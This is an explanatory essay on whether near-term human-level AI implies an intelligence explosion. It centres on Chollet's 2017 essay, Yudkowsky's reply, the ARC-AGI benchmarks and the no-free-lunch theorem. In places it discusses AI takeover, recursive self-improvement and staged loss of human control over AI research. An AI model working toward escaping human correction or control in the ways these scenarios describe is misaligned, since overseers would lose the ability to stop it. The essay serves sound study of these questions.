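# Accepting Near-Term Human-Level AI While Denying an Intelligence Explosion

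## What the position accepts and what it denies

Some AI researchers expect human-level AI within years but deny that it will set off an intelligence explosion. Human-level AI, or AGI (artificial general intelligence), is AI that can do or learn the range of intellectual tasks that people can. In an intelligence explosion, which many others expect to follow, AI systems take over AI research, each generation builds its successor faster than the last, and AI soon far surpasses human ability. Researchers who deny this think that a machine could match people at everything, including AI research, and that progress would still continue at a roughly ordinary pace.

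François Chollet is the clearest case. He created Keras, a widely used toolkit for building neural networks, and ARC-AGI, a series of puzzle and game benchmarks designed to be easy for people and hard for AI that relies on memorized patterns. In November 2017 he published "The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion", which he had first circulated as "The impossibility of intelligence explosion". He has since brought his forecast for human-level AI forward to about 2030, but still holds the essay's conclusion.

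Whether these two views are consistent matters because the best-known story of AI takeover (AI systems gaining lasting control over humanity's future against people's wishes) depends on an intelligence explosion. The Lifeboat Foundation's *The implausibility of intelligence explosion* reproduces the opening of Chollet's essay, where he linked an explosion to the sudden rise of superintelligence, meaning AI far better than the best people at nearly all intellectual work, and to "the accidental end of the human race". He cited a 2015 email survey in which 29 percent of AI researchers called an intelligence explosion likely or highly likely, and another 21 percent thought it a serious possibility. If no explosion can happen, the familiar story lacks a central step, but it is much less obvious whether takeover stops being a worry.

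### Good's argument and the seed AI

The argument that Chollet set out to refute dates from 1965. The mathematician I. J. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. He then reasoned in three steps:

1. An ultraintelligent machine surpasses people at every intellectual activity.
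2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow at once, leaving human intelligence far behind.

The reasoning holds for one step, since if people could design an ultraintelligent machine, a better designer than people should be able to design a better one. But an explosion requires further steps, with each gain large enough and quick enough to bring on the next, and Good supports that part of the argument only with the word "unquestionably". The philosopher David Thorstad challenges this part in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, arguing that the idea of an explosion rests on growth assumptions that its leading philosophical defenders, David Chalmers and Nick Bostrom, have not supported well enough.

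Good's account of the intelligence explosion also left open whether people could control the machine. He wrote that the ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". People who quote him often drop this condition.

His argument starts from a machine that already far surpasses everyone and does not explain how anyone would build it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written on the dangers of AI since the 1990s, proposed a lower starting point, which he called a "seed AI". In Chollet's description, a seed AI has general problem-solving abilities slightly above those of humans. It starts designing better AIs, setting off a loop that overtakes human intelligence by orders of magnitude in a short time. Yudkowsky answered Chollet's essay within weeks in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence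 explosion* (2017), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). He accepted the description as more or less what he had meant when he coined the term in 1998.

The seed version of the argument is a greater challenge for anybody who expects human-level AI soon. Someone who thinks Good's machine is a century away can accept his whole argument without worry. But a seed AI needs to be only a little better than people, so a forecaster who expects human-level AI in 2030 is also predicting a seed AI not long after. Chollet states his opponents' case fairly in a podcast interview with Lex Fridman, excerpted in AI Podcast Clips' *Many People are Einstein but in the Patent Clerk Days*. They argue that building a general problem-solver is itself a problem, so the finished system could work on it, perhaps better than people can, and repeatedly improve its own algorithm.

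### Four questions that come apart

The economics writer Noah Smith (2026), in *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?*, says that almost every discussion of AI safety he hears in San Francisco centers on this sort of event. Such discussions tend to treat four questions as one:

- When will human-level AI arrive?
- Can AI improve AI?
- Does that improvement accelerate?
- Do people lose control?

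Human-level AI could arrive soon without doing much to improve AI further. In a hypothetical case, a laboratory finishes a system in 2030 that is as good as its best staff at any intellectual task. Each copy costs as much to run as a whole department, so the laboratory runs only one. Adding one good researcher to a thousand makes no measurable difference to its progress.

A few years later, running costs have fallen and ten thousand copies of the AI are working on the next system. They find real improvements, but the easy ones go first, and the added labor only offsets the added difficulty. So although AI is now improving AI, progress does not accelerate, and a new generation still appears every twelve months and beats its predecessor by the usual margin.

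If the gains instead outpace the rising difficulty of further improvement, successive generations of AI might take twelve months, then six, then three. Progress would be accelerating, but the staff might still be in control if they can test each successor before putting it to work, understand the results, and stop the sequence when they don't like what they find.

Most of the dispute is about the difference between the steady laboratory and the accelerating one. With intervals of 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 months, the accelerating laboratory produces its fourth new generation after 22.5 months, while the steady laboratory takes 48 months. If the halving continued forever, the accelerating laboratory would produce an unlimited number of generations within 24 months. No physical process behaves like that, so the halving must stop at some point. The disagreement is about whether it stops after AI has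 far surpassed people or well before.

Exponential growth is not necessarily an explosion. A blog post from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP) gives the example of a savings account that earns 1 percent interest. The balance grows exponentially, but the owner never experiences a "wealth explosion". Exponential growth at a high enough rate would be different, so describing growth as exponential does little to establish whether it is explosive unless the rate is specified.

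Answering "no" to one of these questions does not always mean answering "no" to the next. The laboratory that releases one generation a year could also lose control of its systems, for instance by handing them decisions each year that nobody can later take back. Loss of control also comes in degrees. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) distinguishes the point when AI has taken over AI research, the point after which human decisions can no longer change the outcome, and the point when AIs are visibly in charge. These points could be years apart.

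### What the terms commit people to

Recursive self-improvement is AI doing the research that produces better AI, which then does that research better. Writers differ widely on what qualifies. In Yudkowsky's 2008 version, which the AI researcher Nathan Lambert (2026) quotes in *Lossy self-improvement*, someone gives an AI the problem "redesign your own cognitive algorithms". Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* uses "full" recursive self-improvement for the point at which AI can repeatedly help to build more powerful successors with minimal human guidance. Chollet's 2017 essay uses the term far more loosely, counting robots that manufacture better robots, empires whose conquests fund further conquest, and money that earns more money. Eryk Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, asks what exactly the "self" in the phrase is,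 which is a fair question when usage varies this much. On Chollet's reading, recursive self-improvement has long existed, so he can affirm it without conceding anything about an explosion.

Takeoff is the passage from human-level to far superhuman AI. A fast takeoff takes days to months, and a slow one takes years to decades. Enthusiasts also call a fast takeoff "FOOM", a term Smith uses when introducing *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), a guest essay by the futurist Ramez Naam, who doubts that runaway self-improvement is coming. Takeoff is a claim about duration, not cause. People could in principle bring about a fast takeoff by finding a much better method, so refuting seed AI would not quite refute fast takeoff. Yudkowsky noted in his reply that Go programs had just improved very quickly without anything he would call seed AI. By then he preferred to ask a broader question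 about "capability gain", meaning how the power of a thinking system grows with more resources and further optimization.

The most prominent recent definition of an intelligence explosion comes from Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*. They define it as a dramatic AI-driven acceleration of AI progress that compresses advances that would otherwise take years into months or less. In their account, AI systems enlarge the effective research workforce, which produces better AI systems, which enlarge the workforce again. Diminishing returns counteract this growth. Progress accelerates only while the growth in research labor outweighs diminishing returns, holds its rate if the two balance, and slows if diminishing returns dominate. Chan and colleagues think the evidence, though preliminary and mixed, makes acceleration a serious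 possibility. Their co-authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, who all wrote in a personal capacity, as Alina Maria Stan (2026) reported in *The window for action may close*.

Chan and colleagues define an explosion by its pace, while Thorstad focuses on the result, describing self-improving agents that quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average human. A burst that packed five years of progress into six months and then stalled would be an explosion under the first definition but might well not be one under the second. In the full sense, an explosion requires both a pace that keeps rising and a result far beyond human ability, so a skeptic can deny it by denying either.

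### Chollet's statements from 2017 to 2026

Chollet has at different times denied both near-term human-level AI and an intelligence explosion. His website lists an August 2012 piece, "The Singularity Is Not Coming", with the summary that scientific progress has been linear despite exponential investment. In July 2017 he wrote that "we are still very far from human-level AI". His essay of November 27, 2017, attributed the idea of an explosion to a "profound misunderstanding" of intelligence and of how self-augmenting systems behave.

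Chollet's essay gives a divided answer on whether AI can improve AI. He asked whether future superhuman AIs would be able to develop AI greater than themselves, and replied "No, no more than any of us can." He then said he expected AIs to contribute to civilization, and civilization to use them to extend the AIs it produces. He saw the improver as the whole society with its tools, which improves at what he called a roughly linear pace. He stated different fears in "What Worries Me About AI", a March 2018 essay that told developers not to use AI to manipulate their users.

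In 2024 he and Mike Knoop launched the $1 million ARC Prize for progress on his benchmark. The title of the Dwarkesh Podcast interview that accompanied the launch, *LLMs won't lead to AGI*, states his view of large language models (the text-trained systems behind chatbots). He complained that people who expected otherwise were "confusing skill and intelligence". He gave the shorter forecast later, after OpenAI's o3 model had done well on ARC-AGI. He also co-founded Ndea, a laboratory that is pursuing general intelligence with its own approach.

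ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, puts AI agents in unfamiliar games. Fast Company Middle East's *A top AI researcher explains the limitations of current models* connects the test to Chollet's long-standing argument that current models cope badly with novel situations. That same month, Chollet discussed "AGI by 2030?" on Lightcone (2026), the podcast of the startup investor Y Combinator. According to the episode notes, he still thinks general intelligence may need a fundamentally different approach from today's.

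Chollet also denies that AI will end up far beyond human intelligence. In *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar*, Alex Towell quotes and disputes an undated post in which Chollet wrote, "Intelligence is a conversion ratio, with an optimality bound". Chollet compared raising it to making a ball rounder: once the ball is nearly spherical, further work adds little. This is a stronger claim than the one about linear progress, because slow progress could still eventually take AI far past people, whereas a low ceiling would keep it near them permanently, at least in intelligence as Chollet defines it.

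He now expects human-level AI much sooner than he once did, but he still denies that an intelligence explosion will happen. The 2017 argument about pace did not require human-level AI to be remote, so the nearer date does not refute it. It does mean that someone can test the argument sooner.

Others now hold positions close to his. Lambert grants that self-improvement is real but denies that it leads to a fast takeoff. The Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan draws finer distinctions, insisting on separating six things: delegating tasks to AI, automating them, automating a whole process, faster progress, recursive self-improvement and an intelligence explosion.

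The dispute has become practical in late 2026 because laboratories now say that AI does part of their research. According to Anthropic figures cited by Chan and colleagues, AI completed 26 percent of the company's R&D work in August with only high-level human supervision. Salvaggio reports that METR, an outside evaluator, attributes most of a recent speed-up at Anthropic to AI assistance. But Axios reported that month that people still select the research goals, validate the results and oversee the computing infrastructure, so the self-improvement loop that Good and Yudkowsky described is not yet complete.

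## Human-level AI and why Chollet now expects it soon

Chollet forecasts human-level AI for about 2030, and he uses the phrase more specifically than most people do. He means AI that can pick up any new skill a person can, with no more practice than a person needs. An AI that could do every job in an office would not meet this standard if it had needed a million worked examples of each job.

### Intelligence as efficient learning

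Chollet set out this standard in a 2019 paper, "On the Measure of Intelligence". He defined a system's intelligence as its efficiency at acquiring new skills over a specified range of tasks, given its prior knowledge and experience. He specifies a range because he denies that any intelligence is completely general. Skill at a single task counts for little, since developers can produce it without making the system better at learning other tasks. A chess program may play superbly because programmers built chess knowledge into it or because it played millions of practice games, but it will still play badly if somebody changes the rules.

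For one task, and without some weighting terms, his formula is:

> intelligence = generalization difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)

Chollet expresses each quantity as a share of the shortest program that solves the task:

- Priors are the part of that program the system already has before it starts learning.
- Experience is the relevant information the system receives while learning, including whatever it fails to absorb.
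- Generalization difficulty is the part of the program that a learner cannot get from the simplest rule that fits the practice examples. It is high when the test differs a lot from the practice.

The full formula averages over many tasks and many possible courses of training, and gives more weight to more valuable skills.

Suppose a person and a program both master a puzzle with a generalization difficulty of 0.5, and both start with priors of 0.3. The person needs 0.2 of experience, so the ratio is 0.5 ÷ (0.3 + 0.2), or 1. The program needs 4.7, so its ratio is 0.5 ÷ (0.3 + 4.7), or 0.1. They solve the puzzle equally well, but by Chollet's measure the person is ten times as intelligent.

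Nobody can calculate the formula for a real system, because no general method exists for finding the shortest program that solves a task. Chollet's practical substitute was the first version of ARC-AGI, which he published with the paper. Its puzzles keep both terms of the denominator small. Each one comes with only a few examples, and a solver needs only the kind of knowledge that young children have, such as what an object is, how to count, and some simple geometry. Here is a made-up puzzle in the same style, with dots for empty squares and letters for colors (blue, red, green and yellow):

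```
     Example 1               Example 2               Test
 input      output       input      output       input      output

B B . .    R R . .      . . . G    . . . .      . R . .
B B . .    R R . .      . . . .    . . . .      . R R .       ?
. . . .    . . . .      Y Y Y .    G G G .      . . . .
. . . R    . . . .      . . . .    . . . .      B . . .
```

Example 1 fits a simple rule: blue squares turn red and red squares disappear. Example 2 rules this out because it changes despite containing no blue or red. A rule that fits both examples is that the larger shape takes the color of the single square, which then disappears. In the test, the L-shape should therefore turn blue and everything else should be empty. A solver using the first rule would erase the L and leave one red square in the corner.

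People do this within seconds. Chollet calls the ability fluid intelligence, which means working out problems one was not prepared for rather than applying memorized skills. Each test puzzle has its own rule, so memorizing the rules of other puzzles should not help much.

His standard only partly matches what Good's argument requires. Good needed a machine that excels at designing machines, which is a skill, and developers can produce skill with enough training. AI might therefore take over much of AI research before it learns as efficiently as people do. But researchers keep running into problems unlike anything in the training data, and an inefficient learner may get stuck on them. Chollet's date for human-level AI is thus only a rough guide to when AI could start improving itself.

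### The o3 test of December 2024

For five years, results on the benchmark supported Chollet's low opinion of large language models. GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020 and GPT-4o only 5% in 2024, although the models had grown enormously in between. Simple programs that tried combinations of operations by brute force had scored up to 50% years earlier. Chollet explained the low scores by arguing that a language model stores millions of small programs absorbed from human writing, fetches the one that matches the prompt, and runs it. In his view, this can produce any level of skill at any task with enough training data, but it fails when no stored program fits.

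In December 2024 OpenAI let ARC Prize, the foundation that now runs the benchmark, test a preview of o3, a model that reasons at length before it answers. Chollet described the outcome in ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024). The main test used 100 "semi-private" tasks, which ARC Prize keeps unpublished to guard against memorized answers. It ran o3 at two levels of computing:

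| Setting | Attempts per task | Score | Cost per task | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low compute | 6 | 75.7% | $26 | $2,680 |
| High compute (about 172 times as much) | 1,024 | 87.5% | $4,560 | $456,000 |

The costs are estimates that ARC Prize later revised, using the price of the related o3-pro model. By those figures, the extra computing solved about twelve more tasks, at roughly $38,000 each. ARC Prize had paid people about $5 a task. But even the cheaper run scored fifteen times as high as GPT-4o, so Chollet denied that o3 had succeeded by brute force and called the result a "genuine breakthrough".

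To deal with a new problem, a system needs knowledge and a way to recombine it into a new program for that problem. Earlier language models had abundant knowledge, but Chollet thought they lacked the second ability and that o3 had acquired it. OpenAI had not published the details of how o3 worked, but Chollet speculated that it searched for a solution. It would write out many possible chains of thought, each in effect a set of instructions for solving the puzzle, and an evaluating model would guide the choice among them. Each attempt in the ARC Prize test ran to about 56,000 tokens (word fragments), which left plenty of room to try approaches and abandon them.

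The result also had weaknesses. OpenAI had trained the tested model on 75 percent of ARC-AGI's public training set, and ARC Prize had no version without that training to compare it with. The test puzzles follow different rules from the training puzzles, but practice on the format must have helped, and nobody outside OpenAI knew how much. Other systems could also score well, as a combination of low-compute entries to ARC Prize's own contest could reach 81 percent on a private test set. The new finding was that a model from the general-purpose GPT line could do it. OpenAI also confirmed that the publicly released o3 of April 2025 was not the version ARC Prize had tested.

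Chollet did not think o3 was AGI. It still failed some very easy tasks, and he expected it to score below 30% on the forthcoming ARC-AGI-2, where a smart person with no training would score over 95%. He also saw two deeper limits. o3's programs were instructions in ordinary language, so it could not run them to see whether they worked and had to rely on another model to evaluate them. It also depended on examples of reasoning labeled by human experts, whereas DeepMind's AlphaZero had learned board games by playing against itself. He wrote that AGI would be here when people could no longer make up tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI.

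A few weeks later he described the achievement even more modestly, saying that ARC-AGI-1 was the most basic test of fluid intelligence he had been able to design. Passing it therefore showed that a system had some fluid intelligence but gave little indication of how close it was to a person. Chollet did not discuss an intelligence explosion in the o3 report, so it is evidence only for the first half of his position.

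### How the forecast moved

In May 2024, before o3, Chollet said AI would not match people's efficiency at learning skills within five years. In August 2025, he said his estimate had dropped from about ten years to about five. In the March 2026 Lightcone interview, he gave an estimate of about 2030 or the early 2030s.

These statements differ less than they appear to. Human-level AI in 2030 would not contradict what he said in May 2024, since five years from then is May 2029. The main change is the one he described in August 2025, from roughly 2035 to roughly 2030, and his March 2026 forecast was almost the same.

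He says he changed his mind because of test-time adaptation. Older models are fixed once training ends. Newer methods let a model change its own state while it works on an unfamiliar problem, for example by writing a new program or chain of thought for it. The Decoder reports that he regards 2024 as the pivotal year in this shift, and that scores on his benchmark started to rise significantly only then. He had long held that larger models trained on more text would never reach human-level AI. When the laboratories tried something else and it worked, he concluded that an obstacle he had expected to last a decade was being overcome.

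It is debatable how far this vindicates Chollet. He credits a new idea, and GPT-4 could not have produced o3's results with any amount of extra computing. But one could also say that the laboratories had found a second thing to scale up, the computing a model uses while answering, and o3's score did rise with it. A commenter in a Hacker News thread started by intenex argued similarly that larger models with more computing usually solve the ARC puzzles and that no new ideas are needed. If that is right, progress depends more on money and chips than Chollet allows, and less on insights whose timing nobody can predict.

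Chollet's laboratory, Ndea, plans to replace neural networks with compact symbolic programs. The Lightcone interview also covered whether AGI could fit in 10,000 lines of code. A general learner that small would resemble Yudkowsky's seed AI more closely than any system the large laboratories now run. Chollet would presumably answer that even a short program that learns efficiently needs something to learn from, so it would not take off by itself.

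### ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3 by the end of 2026

ARC-AGI-2, which ARC Prize launched in 2025, also used colored grids, but with harder rules. ARC-AGI-3 replaced the grids with small turn-based games. Players get no instructions and have to learn what the controls do, what counts as winning, and how to win by playing. People can solve all of the games, but the best AI model at the March 2026 launch scored 0.37%.

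Both tests have since fallen to the leading models. The following scores are a selection from ARC Prize's *Results*:

| Model | Date (2026) | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI GPT-5.6 | July 9 | 92.5% | 7.78% |
| Anthropic Claude Opus 5 | July 24 | 90.4% | 30.16% |
| OpenAI GPT-6 | September 2 | 95.0% | 99.95% |
| Anthropic Claude Sonnet 5.5 | September 28 | 83.9% | 72.44% |
| Thinking Machines Inkling 2 Small | November 5 | 81.7% | 2.55% |
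| Anthropic Claude Fable 5.2 | November 9 | 93.8% | 97.72% |
| Google Gemini 4 Carbon | November 10 | 94.2% | 99.09% |
| OpenAI GPT-6.2 | November 17 | 95.8% | 100.00% |

GPT-6.2 has reached the level on ARC-AGI-2 that Chollet expected of a smart person, less than two years after he predicted that o3 would score under 30%. The scores in the ARC-AGI-3 column are harder to interpret because they depend heavily on the harness, the software that controls which tools a model has and what it remembers between steps.

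ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports the model's scores with two harnesses. With the standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, Astra carried forward only the notes it chose to write down, and it scored 62.7%. With the Provider Adapter, which also preserved its hidden reasoning between moves and compressed long histories, it scored 99.9% for less money, and 96.7% even with its reasoning effort set to "none". OpenAI had found the same effect in July. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported that GPT-5.6 scored three times as high when it could keep its reasoning and compress its history.

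Many news reports compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% scored by GPT-5.6, which had used the standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the like-for-like comparison is 62.7% against 7.8%, and acknowledges that TNW's own launch coverage made the same mistake. Even like for like, the score rose eightfold in two months.

The score from the standard harness is better for ranking models, and ARC Prize believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games under those conditions. The score with OpenAI's adapter seems fairer for comparing AI with people, since a person playing a game remembers what they were thinking one move ago. Chollet's formula suggests that any knowledge of the puzzles that engineers build into a harness should count as priors and lower the result. OpenAI's adapter uses general features available to any developer,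 which are hard to count as knowledge of the puzzles. The same may not be true of a harness that Nvidia built, which according to TNW took Claude Opus 5 from 30.2% to clearing every level.

The most important result for Chollet's definition is that Astra, with the adapter, needed fewer actions than people typically did. Before the launch, ARC Prize had about 500 members of the public play the games and calculated the median number of actions among those who finished each level. Astra beat that median on 96 percent of levels and used about half as many actions on average. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than AI even after AI could complete the games. Instead, once a leading model works out the rules of a game, it generally plays about as efficiently as people do.

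The number of actions a player needs in an unfamiliar game is a fair proxy for the experience term in the formula, and Astra needed fewer than the typical player. But the formula also accounts for priors, and nobody outside OpenAI knows how much practice on similar games went into Astra's training. By Chollet's measure, a heavily prepared system that learns a game in twenty moves is less intelligent than an unprepared person who does the same. Chollet had warned in February 2026 that scores would climb quickly if the big laboratories targeted the benchmark directly.

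Astra also seems to have overcome one of the two limits that Chollet saw in o3, which could only write instructions in words and have another model judge them. In a separate trial, ARC Prize gave Astra a sandbox where it could run its programs and find out if they were wrong. Astra built its own tools for each game. For a maze with guards and moving patrols, it wrote programs for finding routes, for combat and for the patrols, and another to check its predictions against what happened on screen.

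Much cheaper systems can do something similar. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry to ARC Prize's 2026 contest built on an open-source model, with no internet access and at most four modest graphics processors. Its agents try a few moves, then write down which rules they have confirmed, which guesses they have ruled out and which scripts are worth keeping. They learn each game only from these files and the text in their context, and the model's weights are never adjusted to the test games. The system scored 87.22% on ARC-AGI-2 and 75.56% on ARC-AGI-3 on the public leaderboards. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports the final results on the private ARC-AGI-2 tasks, which came out on December 4. The winner scored 91.25%, compared with 24.03% for the previous year's winner. Faisal also notes that GPT-6.2's perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 relied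 on a provider adapter.

So adaptation at test time, the reason Chollet gave for his shorter forecast, is now common and fairly cheap. It is less clear how far it carries over to other work. Astra made a large jump on unfamiliar games, but TNW reports that it scored 61 on a broad index of model abilities from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, the same as the model it replaced. Either the index misses something important, or skill at small puzzle games is less general than it seems.

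OpenAI announced the "AGI era" with Astra. ARC Prize declined to call Astra AGI because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, while the world is messier and more open-ended. Its co-founder Mike Knoop wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet". By Chollet's 2024 criterion, the question remains open until ARC Prize tries again to find tasks that are easy for people and hard for AI. For its next benchmarks, the foundation is considering, among other things, how to evaluate recursive self-improvement.

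### The new date and the 2017 essay

Chollet had expected ARC-AGI-3 to last about a year. After Astra's result, he wrote in a post quoted in the same Hacker News thread that progress had come "about 2x faster than I anticipated" and that its speed would surprise many people. He also moved his AGI forecast earlier, according to Pixel Magazine's *GPT-6 Astra baralha benchmarks, mas acelera previsão de AGI* (2026), a Portuguese summary of a report by The Decoder. The summary does not give the new forecast year.

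Chollet's 2017 essay gave a much longer time scale, describing superhuman AIs as "developed collectively over centuries". That phrase is about superhuman AI and the 2030 forecast is about human-level AI, so both could be true if going from human-level to superhuman AI took a very long time. That is hard to believe now. Less than nine years after the essay, OpenAI released a system that is already superhuman in one narrow respect, since it needs half as many moves as the typical person to learn an unfamiliar game.

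Chollet has dropped the essay's premise that human-level AI would take a long time to arrive. Its premise that such AI would be built collectively has held up better. Large organizations build today's models, which learn from what millions of people have written, and even Frieder's small system owed its scores to many separate choices in design and training, none of them decisive alone. Chollet still holds the essay's other premises: that intelligence is always specialized, that a mind can do only as much as its environment and culture allow, and that bottlenecks keep self-improving systems to a roughly linear pace. In 2025 he described AIs that share what they learn with one another, but he still did not expect an intelligence explosion.

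The ARC scores are poor evidence about whether progress is linear. Scores on a test often stay near zero until a system can do most of what the test requires, and then shoot up, so a rise from under 1% to nearly 100% in half a year need not mean that AI progress is explosive. Chollet's record as a forecaster is better evidence. He underestimated the speed of AI progress in 2017, again when he thought AGI was ten years off, if his present view is right, and again with ARC-AGI-3. That record is a reason not to substitute his sense of the field's speed for his arguments for steady progress.

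## Whether there is such a thing as general intelligence

Chollet began his 2017 case against an intelligence explosion by denying that general intelligence exists. Mind Matters' *Software pioneer says general superhuman artificial intelligence is very unlikely* (2018) and Yudkowsky's reply on the MIRI site both quote the passages at length. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. No problem-solving algorithm can outperform random chance across all possible problems. Computer scientists call this the "no free lunch" theorem.
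2. If intelligence is a problem-solving algorithm, it makes sense only in relation to a specific problem.
3. Every known intelligent system is highly specialized. Go programs specialize in Go, octopuses in being octopuses, and people in being human.
4. So a mind depends on its particular body, surroundings, upbringing and problem, and nobody can make it arbitrarily intelligent by improving the brain alone.

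Chollet compared improving the brain alone to speeding up a factory's conveyor belt, which does not increase the factory's output. In this analogy, a seed AI that rewrites its own code is improving only the brain. If the argument is sound, the AI's self-improvement should stall early, however good the first version is.

### What the theorem proves

Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, restates a result that he first published in the 1990s. A problem here is a function *f* that gives every candidate solution a value. A search algorithm decides which candidate to test next, given the results so far, and never tests the same one twice. Let Φ be any measure of how good the values are after *m* tests. Then for any two algorithms A and B:

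> Σ E(Φ | f, m, A) = Σ E(Φ | f, m, B)

The sums run over every possible function *f*, and each function counts equally.

In a toy example, three boxes stand in a row, and each holds a prize (1) or is empty (0), so there are eight possible arrangements. A player may open two boxes, starting with the left one. The "clustering" rule is based on the assumption that prizes lie next to each other, so the player opens the middle box after finding a prize and the right box after finding nothing. The "opposite" rule reverses these choices.

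| Arrangement | Prizes found by the clustering rule | Prizes found by the opposite rule |
|---|---|---|
| 000 | 0 | 0 |
| 001 | 1 | 0 |
| 011 | 1 | 1 |
| 100 | 1 | 1 |
| 110 | 2 | 1 |
| 111 | 2 | 2 |
| 010 | 0 | 1 |
| 101 | 1 | 2 |
| Total | 8 | 8 |

Both rules average one prize per game, and so would a player who opened boxes at random. They tie because every arrangement is counted once. Whatever the first box held, each of the other boxes holds a prize in half of the remaining arrangements, so the first box gives no clue to the rest. But if the last two arrangements never occur, the clustering rule wins by seven prizes to five, because its assumption fits the arrangements that do occur. In Wolpert's general version, an algorithm's performance depends on how well it is "aligned" with the problems it is actually given. He uses the equal weighting as a mathematical tool and warns readers not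 to take it as a description of the world.

A world that fit the equal weighting would have almost no patterns. Of all the binary sequences 1,000 digits long, fewer than one in a thousand have a description 11 or more digits shorter than the sequence itself. An average over all possible problems is therefore almost entirely an average over noise, and a mind that cannot predict noise is not missing anything useful. The theorem does not rule out the machine that Good's argument required, which is one that surpasses people at the intellectual work people do.

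The no free lunch theorem shows that every learner has to assume some kind of pattern. Wolpert points out that knowing the world has patterns is not enough to determine which algorithm to use. Researchers usually choose the method that does best on data they held back from training. Without some assumption about the world, there is no mathematical reason to prefer this to choosing the method that does worst. Chollet makes that assumption when he keeps ARC-AGI tasks secret to find out how well a system generalizes. Scientists also make it whenever they test a theory against new observations, so if the theorem refuted general intelligence, it would refute the scientific method too.

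In *Quickies*, a December 2017 blog post, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson called the theorem trivial and thought citing it to show the limits of AI was "not a promising sign". He found some valuable criticisms in Chollet's essay, but nothing close to what computer scientists expect of an impossibility proof. He considered Chollet's certainty as unwarranted as the futurist Ray Kurzweil's near-certainty on the other side. Changing "impossibility" to "implausibility" in the title partly addresses that complaint.

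### Laplace's rule and the 73 percent coin

Yudkowsky used a coin to show how one method can be more general than another without being good at everything. Imagine a coin that lands heads 73 percent of the time, and a specialized rule that always gives heads a 73 percent chance. The alternative is Laplace's rule of succession, which starts by treating every possible bias as equally likely. After *M* heads and *N* tails, it puts the chance of heads on the next flip at:

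> (M + 1) ÷ (M + N + 2)

Before any flips, Laplace's rule gives heads a probability of 1/2. After 9 heads in 12 flips it gives 10/14, or 71 percent, and after 146 heads in 200 flips it gives 147/202, or 72.8 percent. By then it predicts the coin almost as well as the specialized rule. If a coin landed heads only 7 percent of the time, 200 flips would bring Laplace's rule to about 7.4 percent, while the specialized rule would still give 73 percent.

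A standard scoring method makes the comparison exact. A forecast costs 1 bit if it gave the actual outcome a probability of 1/2, 2 bits if it gave it 1/4, and so on, so lower totals are better. These are the totals over 200 flips when heads come up in exactly the expected proportion:

| Rule | 73% coin | 7% coin | Fair coin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 73% heads | 168 | 358 | 234 |
| Laplace's rule | 172 | 78 | 204 |
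| Always 50% heads | 200 | 200 | 200 |

Yudkowsky says that a general learning rule may not be a free lunch, but it's "not all that expensive". Laplace's rule loses about 4 bits on the 73 percent coin because it has to learn the bias, but it saves 280 bits on the 7 percent coin. It also loses about 4 bits to the fifty-fifty rule on the fair coin, which has no bias to find.

People are more general than Laplace's rule. Someone who sees HTTHTTHTT soon predicts each flip with near certainty, while Laplace's rule converges on a one-third chance of heads. Solomonoff induction is more general still. It is an idealized method that considers every program that could have produced the sequence and favors the shortest. So in a world with regularities, generality is a matter of degree, and people are somewhere in the middle of the scale.

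The example shows that Chollet's conclusion does not follow from the theorem, but it does not show that an explosion is likely. No computer can run Solomonoff induction in full, and a method slightly more general than a person might be very hard to find or cost too much to run. Yudkowsky said he was only assessing Chollet's arguments, not making the whole case for an explosion.

### Octopus bodies and human specialization

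To support his third premise, Chollet imagined a newborn human brain placed in the body of an octopus at the bottom of the sea. He doubted that it would learn to use its eight limbs, or even survive for more than a few days, because the brain has built-in expectations of hands that grab, a mouth that sucks and eyes on a moving head.

The important question is whether the brain could learn the new body with enough time and care. Survival is a poor test, since a newborn left alone in its own body would die as well. In Yudkowsky's coin analogy, the part of the brain that controls movement might resemble the rule that keeps its estimate at 73 percent forever, or it might resemble Laplace's rule with 72 heads and 26 tails already counted. The second rule also starts at 73 percent, but its estimate falls to 13 percent after a thousand flips of the coin that lands heads 7 percent of the time, and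 to below 8 percent after ten thousand. A brain like that would adapt to an octopus body slowly, but it could do so eventually.

Nobody knows which is closer to the truth, and Yudkowsky doubted that it mattered much. People learn to drive cars and fly airplanes, which their ancestors never did. Given a console and an octopus-like robot, they could practice deliberately or write a machine-learning program to work the arms. A seed AI would do something more like writing the program. Taking three days to master an unfamiliar body would hardly slow it down. The thought experiment makes it plausible that a mind needs some experience of its body, but this is an argument against an explosion only if the mind needs a lot of it.

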